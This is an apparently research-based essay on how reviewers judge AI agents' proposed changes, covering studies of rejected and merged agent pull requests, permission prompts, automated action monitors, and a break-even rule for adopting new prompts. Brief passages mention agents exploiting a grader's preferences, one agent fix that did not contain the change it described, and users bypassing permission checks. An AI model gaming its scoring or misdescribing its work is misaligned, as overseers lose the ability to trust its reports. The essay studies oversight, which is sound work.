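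The label, then, probably explains little of the gap for reviewers who use AI themselves, and most of it would have to come from the changes or the circumstances in which people submitted them. If the shop's reviewer writes prompts with AI every day, for example, distrust of AI authorship is unlikely to explain most of the agent's rejected proposals. For reviewers who don't use AI, the label could plausibly explain the whole gap, so a shop with such a reviewer can't attribute the rejections to attachment to the old prompt until it has tried hiding who wrote each proposal.

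## Are the rejected changes better than what was kept?

Hiding an author's name from reviewers can show whether the name influences them, but to learn whether they were wrong to reject a change, someone has to test it against the version that was kept. Researchers have rarely done this with AI-proposed changes. The closest attempt concerns code meant to make software faster, where anyone can time both versions.

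For *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,262 pull requests that six coding agents had sent to 582 open-source projects by October 2025. Each tried to remove an inefficiency, such as wasted time or memory. The projects had decided on 1,105 of them, merging 625 (57%) and closing 480. Most of the projects are ordinary software rather than AI systems, so this is still indirect evidence about the shop's reviewer.

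### Rejections without reasons

In 61% of the 480 rejections, nobody gave a reason. More than a third of the rejected fixes were closed within a day with no human comment. The most common stated reasons were inactivity (9%), errors or regressions (8%), a design the maintainers didn't want (6%) and doubt about the speed gain (6%). Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 13 cases.

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) also found no clear feedback in 67.9% of 654 rejected pull requests, some of which were written by people. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 by hand and concluded that merge outcomes reflect the way a project works as well as an agent's ability. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which puts the rejection rate for four agents' fixes at 46%, advises developers to steer agents away from low-priority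 issues. A fix for such an issue may work and still not be worth anyone's time.

Some of these closures happened without anyone deciding to reject the change. Devin, one of the six agents, closes its own pull requests after a week without activity. It did this to 37 of the fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, and 26 of those had received no human comment. The projects followed the shop's rule, "hold unless approved", so the old code stayed because nobody responded.

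When reviewers did explain themselves, they sometimes had a good argument. GitHub's agent, Copilot, proposed loading some heavy components later and reported that this cut one module's loading time from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer replied in one sentence that every session would need those components anyway, so the change would only postpone the delay.

### What the merged fixes had in common

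Qi and colleagues found that a project's record of merging agents' pull requests was a better predictor of whether it merged a fix than anything they measured about the fix itself. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests merged 33% of these fixes, while those that had merged over 90% merged 84%. After controlling for which agent wrote the fix, the researchers found no detectable difference based on the kind of inefficiency or whether the fix had tests or a measurement.

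Prejudice for or against agents doesn't fully explain why some projects merge a larger share of agents' changes than others. Some of the difference comes from developers merging work they had asked an agent to write, as happened with 81% of the merged fixes by OpenAI's Codex. A project with a low merge rate may have learned from bad experience with agents.

There is also evidence that the rejections weren't arbitrary. Qi and colleagues gave a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same project, and hid the outcomes. The model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, where guessing would have given about 20. It tended to judge the merged fix easier to read and the rejected one overcomplicated by additions such as new caches and options. But the merged fixes may have been improved during review, and the model may have seen some of the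 outcomes in its training data.

Merged fixes also deleted more code, with deletions making up 26% of the changed lines in the typical merged fix and 15% in the typical rejected one. The difference held within each of the three largest agents and within projects. Reviewers attached to the existing lines of code would presumably prefer additions that left those lines alone. These reviewers leaned toward fixes that deleted more, probably because added code has to be maintained. They could still have been attached to the code's overall design.

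### Running the fixes again

To check the claims, Qi and colleagues drew 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement, and managed to run 23. A Claude Opus agent, without access to the outcomes, ran the same task on the old and new code three times each. In 16 cases it had to devise the task itself. If *r* is the old running cost divided by the new one, a claim held when

measured *r* − 1 ≥ ½ × (claimed *r* − 1)

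If a fix was described as tripling the speed, the new code had to be at least twice as fast. If the description gave no number, the new code had to be at least 1.2 times as fast.

Six of the 23 claims held. Four of the other fixes brought a smaller gain than the rule required, and the remaining 13 failed. Of those 13, six made the software slower, five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one didn't contain the change it described. One failed fix made a calendar application run 25% slower and return half the available time slots for one time zone.

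The researchers also reran 30 merged fixes, and 18 met their standard for delivering an improvement. It is tempting to set 60% against 26% and conclude that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad. Qi and colleagues warn against this, because the two tests differed in almost every respect:

| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Drawn at random, within each language, from fixes that reported a measurement | Chosen by hand from fixes that changed a test and were practical to run |
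| Repetition | 3 runs of each version | 12 runs of each version at each of three workload sizes |
| Standard | At least half the claimed gain, or 1.2 times as fast if there was no number | A clear gain of at least 5%, reaching the claimed number if there was one |
| Result | 6 of 23 | 18 of 30 |

If a fix is proposed without a specific speedup target and makes the code 10% faster, it would pass the test for merged fixes but fail the one for rejected fixes. The results would be reversed for a fix that was meant to double the speed but made the code 1.6 times as fast.

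Comparing only fixes that claimed a specific numerical gain removes some of this problem. The measured gain reached the claimed figure in two of 16 rejected fixes and four of 10 merged ones. This still favours the maintainers' judgement, but with such small groups the difference could easily be chance, and the groups still differ in how they were selected and in the number of runs.

A fix that does less than promised may still be better than the old code, so all ten rejected fixes that brought some gain may have been wrongly rejected, not just the six that succeeded. Two of the ten broke something else. One of those two cut a terminal program's network updates by 75% during bursts of activity, but froze its animation for four seconds when activity was steady. That leaves eight of the 23 rejected fixes, or about 35%, that ran faster without a reported fault. One of the failed fixes could be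 added to these, since it ran almost twice as fast, though the described change wasn't the reason.

The count of eight is probably too high. When the researchers tested the merged fixes more thoroughly, 14 of the 30 changed the software's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention. They didn't test the rejected fixes this way, and some of the eight might have had the same problem. A maintainer could also reasonably refuse a small gain that made the code harder to maintain.

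### The same two lines, a few weeks later

One case in the study comes closer to a proven wrong rejection. Devin proposed deleting two lines from crewAI, software for building groups of cooperating AI agents. According to the proposal's description, those lines put duplicate results into the prompt sent to the language model. A maintainer's account posted an automated review two minutes later, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days.

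About four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that. Two more of Devin's fixes in crewAI also stalled under Devin's account but went through when a person proposed them.

The project later judged the change worth making. But attachment to the old code can't explain the different outcomes, because the old code was the same both times. Distrust of an AI author might explain them, or the developer may have known whom to ask.

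Qi and colleagues compared agents and people more widely, in the five projects that received the most pull requests from both, including crewAI. Between January and June 2025, these projects merged 41% of 1,059 agent pull requests, almost all of them by Devin, and 80% of 953 human ones. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. Among pull requests with that approval, merge rates were nearly the same, at 95% for agents and 96% for people.

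Much of the gap comes from pull requests that nobody other than the author approved. The projects merged 61% of these when a person wrote them, usually because the author merged them, but only 12% when an agent wrote them. If we count only merges by someone other than the author, the merge rates are 39% for agents and 35% for people. So the 39-point gap mostly reflects people's ability to merge their own pull requests, which Devin's account lacked, and a smaller part reflects reviewers' decisions.

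### Adopted patches, shown again as proposals

In an experiment published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three established Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, which are small sets of code changes, and 47 human-written ones. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people but not which ones. All the patches addressed old, real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores AI models by running automated tests on their code. The human patches were the ones the projects had originally adopted to solve those problems.

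The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. The researchers treated this as the most any author could expect and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%. Even with this adjustment in the models' favor, their scores were on average 24 percentage points below their scores on the automated tests, compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged as they stood, even after the adjustment.

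The reviewers rejected some patches because they didn't properly solve the problem, some because they broke other code, and some because they were badly written, for instance wordy or at odds with the project's conventions. As Anthropic's models improved, more of their failures were about code quality rather than function. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after comments.

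These refusals are hard to classify as right or wrong. The reviewers were deciding whether a patch was ready to merge, not whether it was better than the existing code. A clumsy patch that fixes a bug may well be better than code that still has the bug. But if the author can tidy it up in a day, it is sensible to reject the first version and ask for changes.

The figure for human patches matters more for status quo bias. New proposals have to pass review, but code already in a project doesn't have to pass it again. If it did, reviewers might send back about a third of it, judging by these patches. At the shop, a reviewer might turn down the agent's prompt for being wordy without noticing that the current prompt is just as wordy. This could happen even if the reviewer has no attachment to the old prompt, as long as they compare each proposal with an ideal prompt rather than with the one customers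 are getting.

But the experiment doesn't show that the maintainers favoured existing code. The refusals have several other possible explanations, and nobody saw the same patches labelled as current, so there is no acceptance rate to compare with the 68%. With only 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%.

Noise in reviewers' decisions could produce the whole result without any bias. Suppose any reviewer would accept half of a set of 100 patches with 80% probability and the other half with 40%. On average, the first review would accept 40 of the stronger patches and 20 of the weaker ones. Other reviewers judging those 60 independently would accept, on average, 32 of the stronger and 8 of the weaker. That is 40 of 60, or 67%, which is almost exactly the observed rate.

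The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks, because the researchers had to restore old versions of the projects. They knew that the patches had passed a set of tests, but they may still have been more careful than usual. Project standards may have risen since the original merges. The original decisions may have been made by different people, who could have discussed a patch with its author. A refusal meant a request for changes, and the reviewers judged the average human patch to be about 90% of the way to acceptance. If any reviewer recognised a patch that the project had already merged, that would probably have raised the acceptance rate.

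### Security updates that projects left unmerged

Automated security updates offer another way to check whether rejected changes were better than what was kept, because the old version has a known flaw. GitHub's Dependabot service looks for software libraries with published security flaws and opens a pull request to replace each one with a repaired version. It uses fixed rules, not a language model, and the best data on it are old.

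*Securing Dependencies*, by Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues, followed 978 JavaScript projects from June 2019 to May 2020. The projects merged 57% of the 4,195 updates they decided on and declined the rest. The researchers found no project that later reversed a merged update. This suggests that the merged updates seldom caused serious trouble, though developers presumably merged the ones that looked safest.

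The share of updates left unmerged depends heavily on the sample. In *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests*, Alfadel, Costa and colleagues studied an earlier version of Dependabot between June 2017 and April 2020 and found that projects left 35% of security updates unmerged. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) reports a merge rate of about 75%, leaving about 25% unmerged. *Automated Dependency Management* reports an acceptance rate of 59.5% across all updates, not only security ones.

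Most of these unmerged updates were not refused. Alfadel and colleagues found that a newer update had replaced the old one in 51% of cases, and that the project had already updated the library in another 30%. Failed tests accounted for 3%. Dependabot closed about 94% of the unmerged updates. Other accounts closed the rest, which made up around 2% of all the updates in the study.

Mohayeji and colleagues avoided this problem by tracking security flaws instead of pull requests. Developers fixed 53% of 4,978 flaws by merging Dependabot's update and 30% by hand, and left 16% unfixed. They merged about half of the bot's fixes within a day, while half of the manual fixes took at least a month and a half. In 15% of the manual fixes, the developer installed the exact version Dependabot had suggested, even though a newer one was available. Those developers apparently accepted the proposal without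 merging the pull request, although most left no note confirming this.

The unfixed flaws are the best candidates for wrong rejections. They make up 35% (809) of the 2,316 flaws that projects didn't fix through the bot. But some of those projects may have been right to wait. Most developers gave no explanation, but among 213 who did, 28% cited compatibility, mainly the risk that the new version would break their own code. Another 18% gave reasons such as not using the library at all, in which case the flaw may have been harmless. The largest group, 32%, cited how they ran the project, such as managing the code on another site.

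### Wrong rejections and missed improvements

None of these studies establishes what share of rejections were wrong. For speed fixes that came with a measurement, eight of 23 is a rough estimate of the share that might have been wrongly rejected. If those 23 were a random sample of such fixes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 57%. Most rejected fixes came without a measurement, so the estimate may not apply to them. Of the security flaws that projects didn't fix through the bot, 35% were left unfixed. That figure includes some harmless flaws and leaves out the harm done by slow manual fixes.

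Even an exact figure wouldn't reveal how many good proposals a reviewer turns away. Suppose a quarter of all rejections at the shop are wrong and 60% of approvals are right. Here is what that would mean for a strict and a lenient reviewer, each with 100 proposals:

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals rejected | 80 | 20 |
| Improvements among them | 20 | 5 |
| Proposals approved | 20 | 80 |
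| Improvements among them | 12 | 48 |
| Share of all improvements rejected | 20 of 32 (63%) | 5 of 53 (9%) |

The strict reviewer misses most of the improvements and the lenient one misses few, even though the same fraction of each one's rejections is wrong. To calculate the last row, the shop would have to test random samples of both rejected and approved prompts by the same standard. Qi and colleagues tested both groups but used different standards, so their results can't fill in this table.

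It would still be unclear why the improvements were missed. In the crewAI case, where the project later made the rejected change, the most likely causes are distrust of the author and lack of attention. Some reviewers of the eight faster fixes may have preferred the code they already had, but too many rejections came without a stated reason to tell from the records.

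## When do reviewers approve too easily instead?

People approve almost everything in the permission prompts of coding assistants, which is where AI agents ask for approval most often. If reviewers simply disliked change, they would hesitate at these prompts too.

### Commands and plans

Claude Code asks users for approval in two ways. A permission prompt appears when the agent is about to take a single step, such as running a command on the user's computer. A plan appears before the work starts and describes what the agent intends to do for the whole task. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

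Reviewers are therefore 13 times as likely to refuse a plan as a command. Someone with a fixed leaning towards yes or no could still produce this gap, because the proposals probably differ in quality. Most commands are routine, while a plan can go wrong in many ways. Rejecting a plan also wastes little effort, because the agent hasn't done the work yet and can offer another plan.

A 97% approval rate isn't necessarily too high. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI uses in place of the human approver in Codex to stop harmful actions. It approves about 99% of the requests it receives. If Claude Code's users see similar requests, some of their refusals may be unnecessary. To tell whether they approve too easily, we need to know how they respond to bad requests.

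### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands by having 1,053 paid participants use a coding assistant in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of participants refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Participants refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

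Fatigue could explain the fall, and so could experience, since testers who have seen 50 harmless prompts have reason to expect the next to be harmless too. Differences between testers may also explain some of it, because people who click through quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised when the command appeared.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its product, which now uses the automated check by default on several plans. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. They were also approving commands rather than choosing which version of a system would run from then on, so the study can't show whether people are attached to the current version. It does show that asking for approval doesn't by itself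 make people cautious.

People refused far more often in an experiment where bad requests were common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

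The frequency of bad requests may not fully explain the difference. Yan's participants read plain descriptions rather than commands, and their session was short. They were also selective. Of those who reviewed every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Another of Yan's results suggests that fewer prompts may not make people more careful. Some participants first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had mostly chosen "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Setting the rules may have reassured them. Yan recruited some of this group separately, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

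### Why approval is the easiest answer

At a permission prompt, the procedural default is effectively approval, because that default includes whatever the easiest action brings about. The prompt formally works like the shop's "hold unless approved" rule, since the agent waits for an answer. But the person answering asked for the work and wants it finished. Doing nothing leaves them waiting and reading the request takes effort, while approving it takes one key.

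Many people go further and stop the prompts from appearing. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed the permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study with only 16 participants, 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and three said they read the prompts carefully.

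Careful reading may not help much when the prompt is uninformative. A command to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial tools show a raw command on one line, whereas plans and previews of file edits give the user much more information. People may reject so many plans partly because they can see what is wrong with them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had been uninformative (some reports involved both).

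Software practitioners describe the same pressures. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and surveyed another 115. About a third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

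They were still cautious about some requests, though. In the same survey, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they looked harder at unexpected ones. These self-reports probably overstate how careful respondents were. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, but only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command.

### Who looks at agents' pull requests

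A pull request is closer to a lasting change of configuration than a command is, and the approver usually sees the whole edit. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted who had commented on 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in popular GitHub projects. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests within a smaller set of projects that received both:

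| Pull requests | No recorded review | Agents only | People only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From agents, all popular projects | 61% | 23% | 4% | 12% |
| From agents, projects with both | 29% | 41% | 6% | 24% |
| From people, projects with both | 35% | 35% | 17% | 14% |

Only 16% of the agents' pull requests in the full set show any human involvement. But in projects that received both, people took part in about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of other people's, so the lack of human review isn't specific to AI work. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with fewer than 2% of their comments on other people's work.

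Duma and colleagues count a pull request as unreviewed if it has no comments, even if someone read it and approved it silently. Their figures also include pull requests that projects turned down. *On Autopilot?* (2026) separates merged from closed pull requests for changes that people made with AI help. Nobody except the contributor had reviewed or commented on 79% of the merged ones, compared with 60% of the closed ones. Merged changes therefore often had less recorded discussion than rejected ones, though an easy change may need none.

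Silent approval makes a large difference to these statistics. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied merged pull requests in the open-source repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. Where they detected no use of AI, another person had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests, well above Duma and colleagues' 30%. But people had left comments on particular lines in only 20–26% of pull requests from ordinary accounts, so most of the formal reviews may have been little more than an approval.

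Pull requests with signs of AI use had a review rate about eight percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the results by contributor. Volume seemed to matter more. Among accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Human comments per line of code also fell, to less than half their early-2024 level by mid-2026. Reviewers may have been as diligent as before but had more code to review. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code over the same period. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, comments per line would have fallen to about 35% of the old level, close to the 36% that Bodkin and colleagues found for AI-assisted work.

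### When the number of proposals doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests made at a mid-sized software firm between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. Pull requests per active developer reached 2.09 times their earlier level. The total number of pull requests tripled but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

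| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while the number of silent approvals roughly doubled. It looks as if reviewers could give detailed feedback on only a fixed number of changes and approved the rest without comment. But a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it silently. The company was also moving review to AI tools, and late in the period some changes were approved automatically. There was no similar company without the extra workload for comparison.

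The share of pull requests that the firm merged stayed flat, and the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. The flat merge rate is evidence against a general tendency to reject, since overworked reviewers might have left more proposals to expire. It is much weaker evidence that they were still choosing well. Suppose a firm receives 100 proposals a month, of which 80 are improvements. Later it receives 200, of which 160 are improvements, and its reviewers stop reading and approve 90% at random:

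| | While reviewers read | After they stop |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 100 | 200 |
| Improvements approved | 80 | 144 |
| Bad changes approved | 10 | 36 |
| Improvements rejected | 0 | 16 |
| Merge rate | 90% | 90% |
| Approved changes later reverted | 5 | 10 |
| Reverted share | 5.6% | 5.6% |

The merge rate stays the same even though reviewers make more errors of both kinds. The reverted share also stays the same, because in this example people notice half of the bad changes at first but only 10 of 36 later, when they too are busier. If they had still noticed half, the share would have risen to 10%. Flat revert rates are therefore evidence against a large, sudden increase in obviously broken code, which is how He and colleagues interpret theirs. But they are little help in detecting faults that nobody has noticed, and they don't measure how many good changes reviewers rejected.

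There is also some evidence that reviewers at this firm did not rubber-stamp every AI-written change. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Heavy workload seems to have led reviewers to approve some changes without comment and leave others waiting longer.

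### How the same reviewer can make both errors

A busy reviewer tends to take the easiest action, which depends on the procedure. Suppose the shop's reviewer has two hours a day and needs ten minutes to judge a proposed prompt properly. That is enough for 12 proposals, and on average the reviewer correctly approves 60% of them. If 40 arrive, the other 28 get whatever response is easiest:

| Easiest action | Overall approval rate | Errors among the 28 unread proposals |
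|---|---|---|
| Press one key to approve | 88% | About 11 bad prompts approved |
| Leave the proposal in the queue | 18% | About 17 good prompts not adopted |

The reviewer's judgement and attitude to the old prompt are the same in both rows. This could explain why reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* approved more as their workload grew, while many of Devin's fixes expired without a human response. It also leads to predictions that a team could test with proposals whose quality it already knows.

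If this account is right, a reviewer given more proposals should approve a larger share of them when someone is waiting and approval takes one keypress, and a smaller share when the reviewer can ignore proposals without personal consequences. A reviewer attached to the current version would instead favour it under both procedures, even with few proposals to review. If the share approved fell as workload rose, even where approving was easiest, that would count against the account.

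The size of each request should matter too. A reviewer may reject a complete redesign of the shop's prompt because of a single doubtful line, but is more likely to approve the same final text if the agent proposes it as thirty small edits, each reviewed separately. The contrast between commands and plans suggests this but doesn't establish it, because the commands and plans that people saw had different contents. A fair test would present the same redesign both as one request and as a series of small edits.

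Recent experience probably also affects which errors a reviewer makes. After a long run of harmless edits, the reviewer is likely to miss more bad ones, as Anthropic's testers did. After approving a prompt that caused a visible failure, the same person is likely to become stricter and reject more good prompts. When a larger share of proposals are bad, the reviewer is likely to catch a larger fraction of the bad ones, even if the total number of proposals stays the same.

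## When is keeping the current configuration the right decision?

Wrongly approving a change and wrongly rejecting one seldom do equal harm. If a bad prompt would hurt the shop much more than a good one would help it, the reviewer should sometimes reject a change that is probably an improvement. A short calculation shows how sure the reviewer needs to be before approving.

### The break-even rule

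Let *p* be the probability that the proposed prompt is better, *B* the benefit if it is, and *H* the harm if it is worse. Let *S* be the cost of switching, which the shop pays either way. If keeping the old prompt counts as zero, the expected value of approving the new one is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* − *S*

This is positive when

*p* > (*H* + *S*) / (*B* + *H*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It is 50% when benefit and harm are equal and switching costs nothing. When switching costs more than the benefit, the break-even probability is above 100%, so no evidence could justify the change.

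The shop can estimate *p* from its test. Suppose a third of the agent's proposals are better than the current prompt, and the test passes 80% of the better ones and 5% of the worse ones. Out of 300 proposals, 80 of the 100 better ones and 10 of the 200 worse ones pass. A proposal that passes therefore has an 80 in 90 chance of being better, so *p* is about 0.89.

Now suppose *B* = 1, *H* = 4 and *S* = 0.5. The break-even probability is 4.5/5 = 0.90, so the reviewer should narrowly reject. If the shop can easily restore the old prompt, *H* might fall to 1. The break-even probability would then be 1.5/2 = 0.75, and the reviewer should approve the same prompt on the same evidence.

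A reviewer who follows the rule in the first case rejects all 90 proposals that passed the test, including 80 that were improvements. Later retests would show that 89% of these rejections were wrong, but each was the best decision the reviewer could have made at the time. A high share of wrong rejections therefore does not show bias unless we also know how much harm the errors would have done.

But if the test passed 4% of the worse prompts instead of 5%, *p* would rise to 0.91 and the reviewer should approve the change. Few teams know their test's error rate that precisely, so a reviewer close to the threshold can defend either decision.

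The benefit also depends on how long the new prompt will last. If the agent will propose another replacement next week, *B* covers only one week of better answers, but *S* is the same as for a prompt kept for a year. A team whose agent constantly proposes changes may do better by adopting fewer of them.

The rule uses the shop's costs, but the reviewer may weigh a bad prompt differently. If a bad prompt would cost the shop 1 but would feel like 4 to the reviewer who has to explain it, the reviewer will reject at 0.89 when the shop would want approval. This is too cautious for the shop, even if the reviewer has no attachment to the old prompt.

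### How often ideas turn out to be improvements

The assumption that a third of proposals are better comes from experiments in which a company shows some users the existing version of a product and others a changed version. Bing (2013) reported that fewer than a third of ideas improved the metrics they were designed to improve, and that the rate was lower for Bing itself, Microsoft's search engine, because its developers had already optimised it. Dmitriev (2016), in slides on Microsoft's experiments, reports that a third of ideas helped, a third made no significant difference and a third did harm. Bytepawn's *Real-world experiments* quotes Ron Kohavi, who ran experimentation at Bing, as finding that about a third of well-designed tests improved the key metric.

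Other companies may do worse. GrowthBook's *Designing A/B Testing Experiments for Long-Term Growth*, a blog post from a vendor of experimentation software, puts the median organisation's success rate at roughly 10%. In *autoresearch*, Karpathy's agent had a success rate of about 3%. The starting rate matters a great deal, because the shop's test can only multiply the odds that a prompt is better, in this case by 80/5 = 16:

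| Share of proposals that are better | Probability after passing the test | If harm is 4 (threshold 0.90) | If harm is 1 (threshold 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.97 | Approve | Approve |
| 33% | 0.89 | Reject | Approve |
| 10% | 0.64 | Reject | Reject |
| 3% | 0.33 | Reject | Reject |

Which row applies depends on which proposals reach the reviewer. An agent that discards its weaker prompts first will send better ones, so the share could be well above 3%. But if the agent selected its prompts with the same 500 queries as the shop's test, the reviewer can't count a pass on that test as further evidence.

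Bing's experience also suggests that reviewers should be more cautious as a system matures. If early changes fix the obvious faults, there is less left to improve later. A reviewer whose acceptance rate falls over the years may be responding correctly to a falling share of good proposals.

In Dmitriev's data, half of the proposals that weren't better made no detectable difference, whereas the example treats all such proposals as harmful. Suppose instead that 100 of the 300 prompts are better, 100 are equivalent to the current one and 100 are harmful, and that the test passes 80, 5 and 1 of them. The average benefit of an approved prompt is then (80 − 4)/86 = 0.88, or 0.38 after subtracting 0.5 for switching, so approval is worthwhile even with *H* = 4. A test usually catches a large harm more easily than a trivial one, so a reviewer who assumes every mistaken approval will be disastrous is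 too cautious.

That argument works only for harm that the test can detect. A prompt that produces good answers to every test query will pass, even if it occasionally leads the model to promise refunds the shop doesn't owe.

Base rates can also mislead when benefits vary widely. *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) describes a 2012 idea for changing how Bing displayed ad headlines. It needed only a few days of an engineer's time, but it was one of hundreds of ideas, and managers gave it low priority. The change, which *Introduction and Motivation* describes as longer titles, sat unused for months. GrowthBook mentions a Bing improvement worth $120 million, apparently this one. If *B* were 100 instead of 1 in the shop's example, the break-even probability would be about 4%. A low success rate is a good reason to test ideas before adopting them,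 but it rarely justifies leaving an easy one untested.

### The best of a hundred attempts

An agent can draft a hundred new prompts overnight and submit the best, whereas a person might draft three. The best score among a hundred will look good even if none of the prompts is better than the current one.

The shop's proposed prompt fixes 40 answers and breaks 25, for a net gain of 15 from 65 changed results. If it were really no better than the current prompt, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the net gain would typically differ from zero by about 8 answers (the standard deviation, √65). A gain of 15 is nearly two standard deviations, and a single prompt that was no better would do that well only about 4% of the time.

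If an agent makes 100 independent attempts that bring no real improvement, the best will still be about 2.5 standard deviations ahead on average, which here is a lead of about 20 answers. The best of 20 would lead by about 15. The same result is therefore fairly good evidence if the agent tried one prompt, but almost none if it tried 20 and reported the best one. The lead due to chance is smaller when the attempts closely resemble one another, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same queries.

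The reviewer needs to know how many prompts the agent tried and, ideally, how the winning prompt scores on queries the agent has never used. A lead that came from chance should disappear on new queries. But if the agent can test prompts repeatedly on the new set, the winner may again lead only by chance.

Anthropic's automated researchers show that a long search can still find real improvements. Anthropic reports that Claude submitted more than 150 attempts in one run on deception. The study's best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen during their search, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had trained. This would be unlikely if the methods had done well on the original benchmarks only by luck.

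Agents may also learn to exploit the scoring, and new queries don't solve that problem. If a model grades the shop's answers and favours a confident tone, the agent may find a prompt that makes the assistant sound more confident. That prompt will score better on the new queries too. The reviewer would need a different measure, such as people grading a sample of answers, before treating the score as evidence of improvement.

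### When a better average breaks what worked

An update can raise the average score and still fail on cases that the old version got right. Machine-learning researchers often call these failures negative flips. They can do more harm than other errors when people have learned where they can rely on a system.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which online workers decided whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting the advice earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and its errors followed a pattern that workers could learn, such as getting every blue square wrong.

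After 75 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed errors, and their results improved. For others, it also introduced new errors, and they did worse than workers whose Marvin had not improved. Until this second group learned the new pattern of errors, they trusted Marvin when it was wrong.

Based on accuracy alone, the update should have produced a gain. At these rates, someone who accepted every recommendation would have earned nothing on average before the update and about 1 cent per object after it. The loss occurred because the update didn't match what the workers had learned. But part of it came from the transition itself, and with only 75 objects, workers had little time to make it up. The same disruption matters less if people will use the new version for years.

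Bansal and colleagues also measured how often new errors appear without anyone intending them. They trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The second classifier was better in all six comparisons. They then calculated

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

The results ranged from 40% to 76%. In the worst comparison, the better classifier misclassified 60% of the cases that its predecessor had classified correctly.

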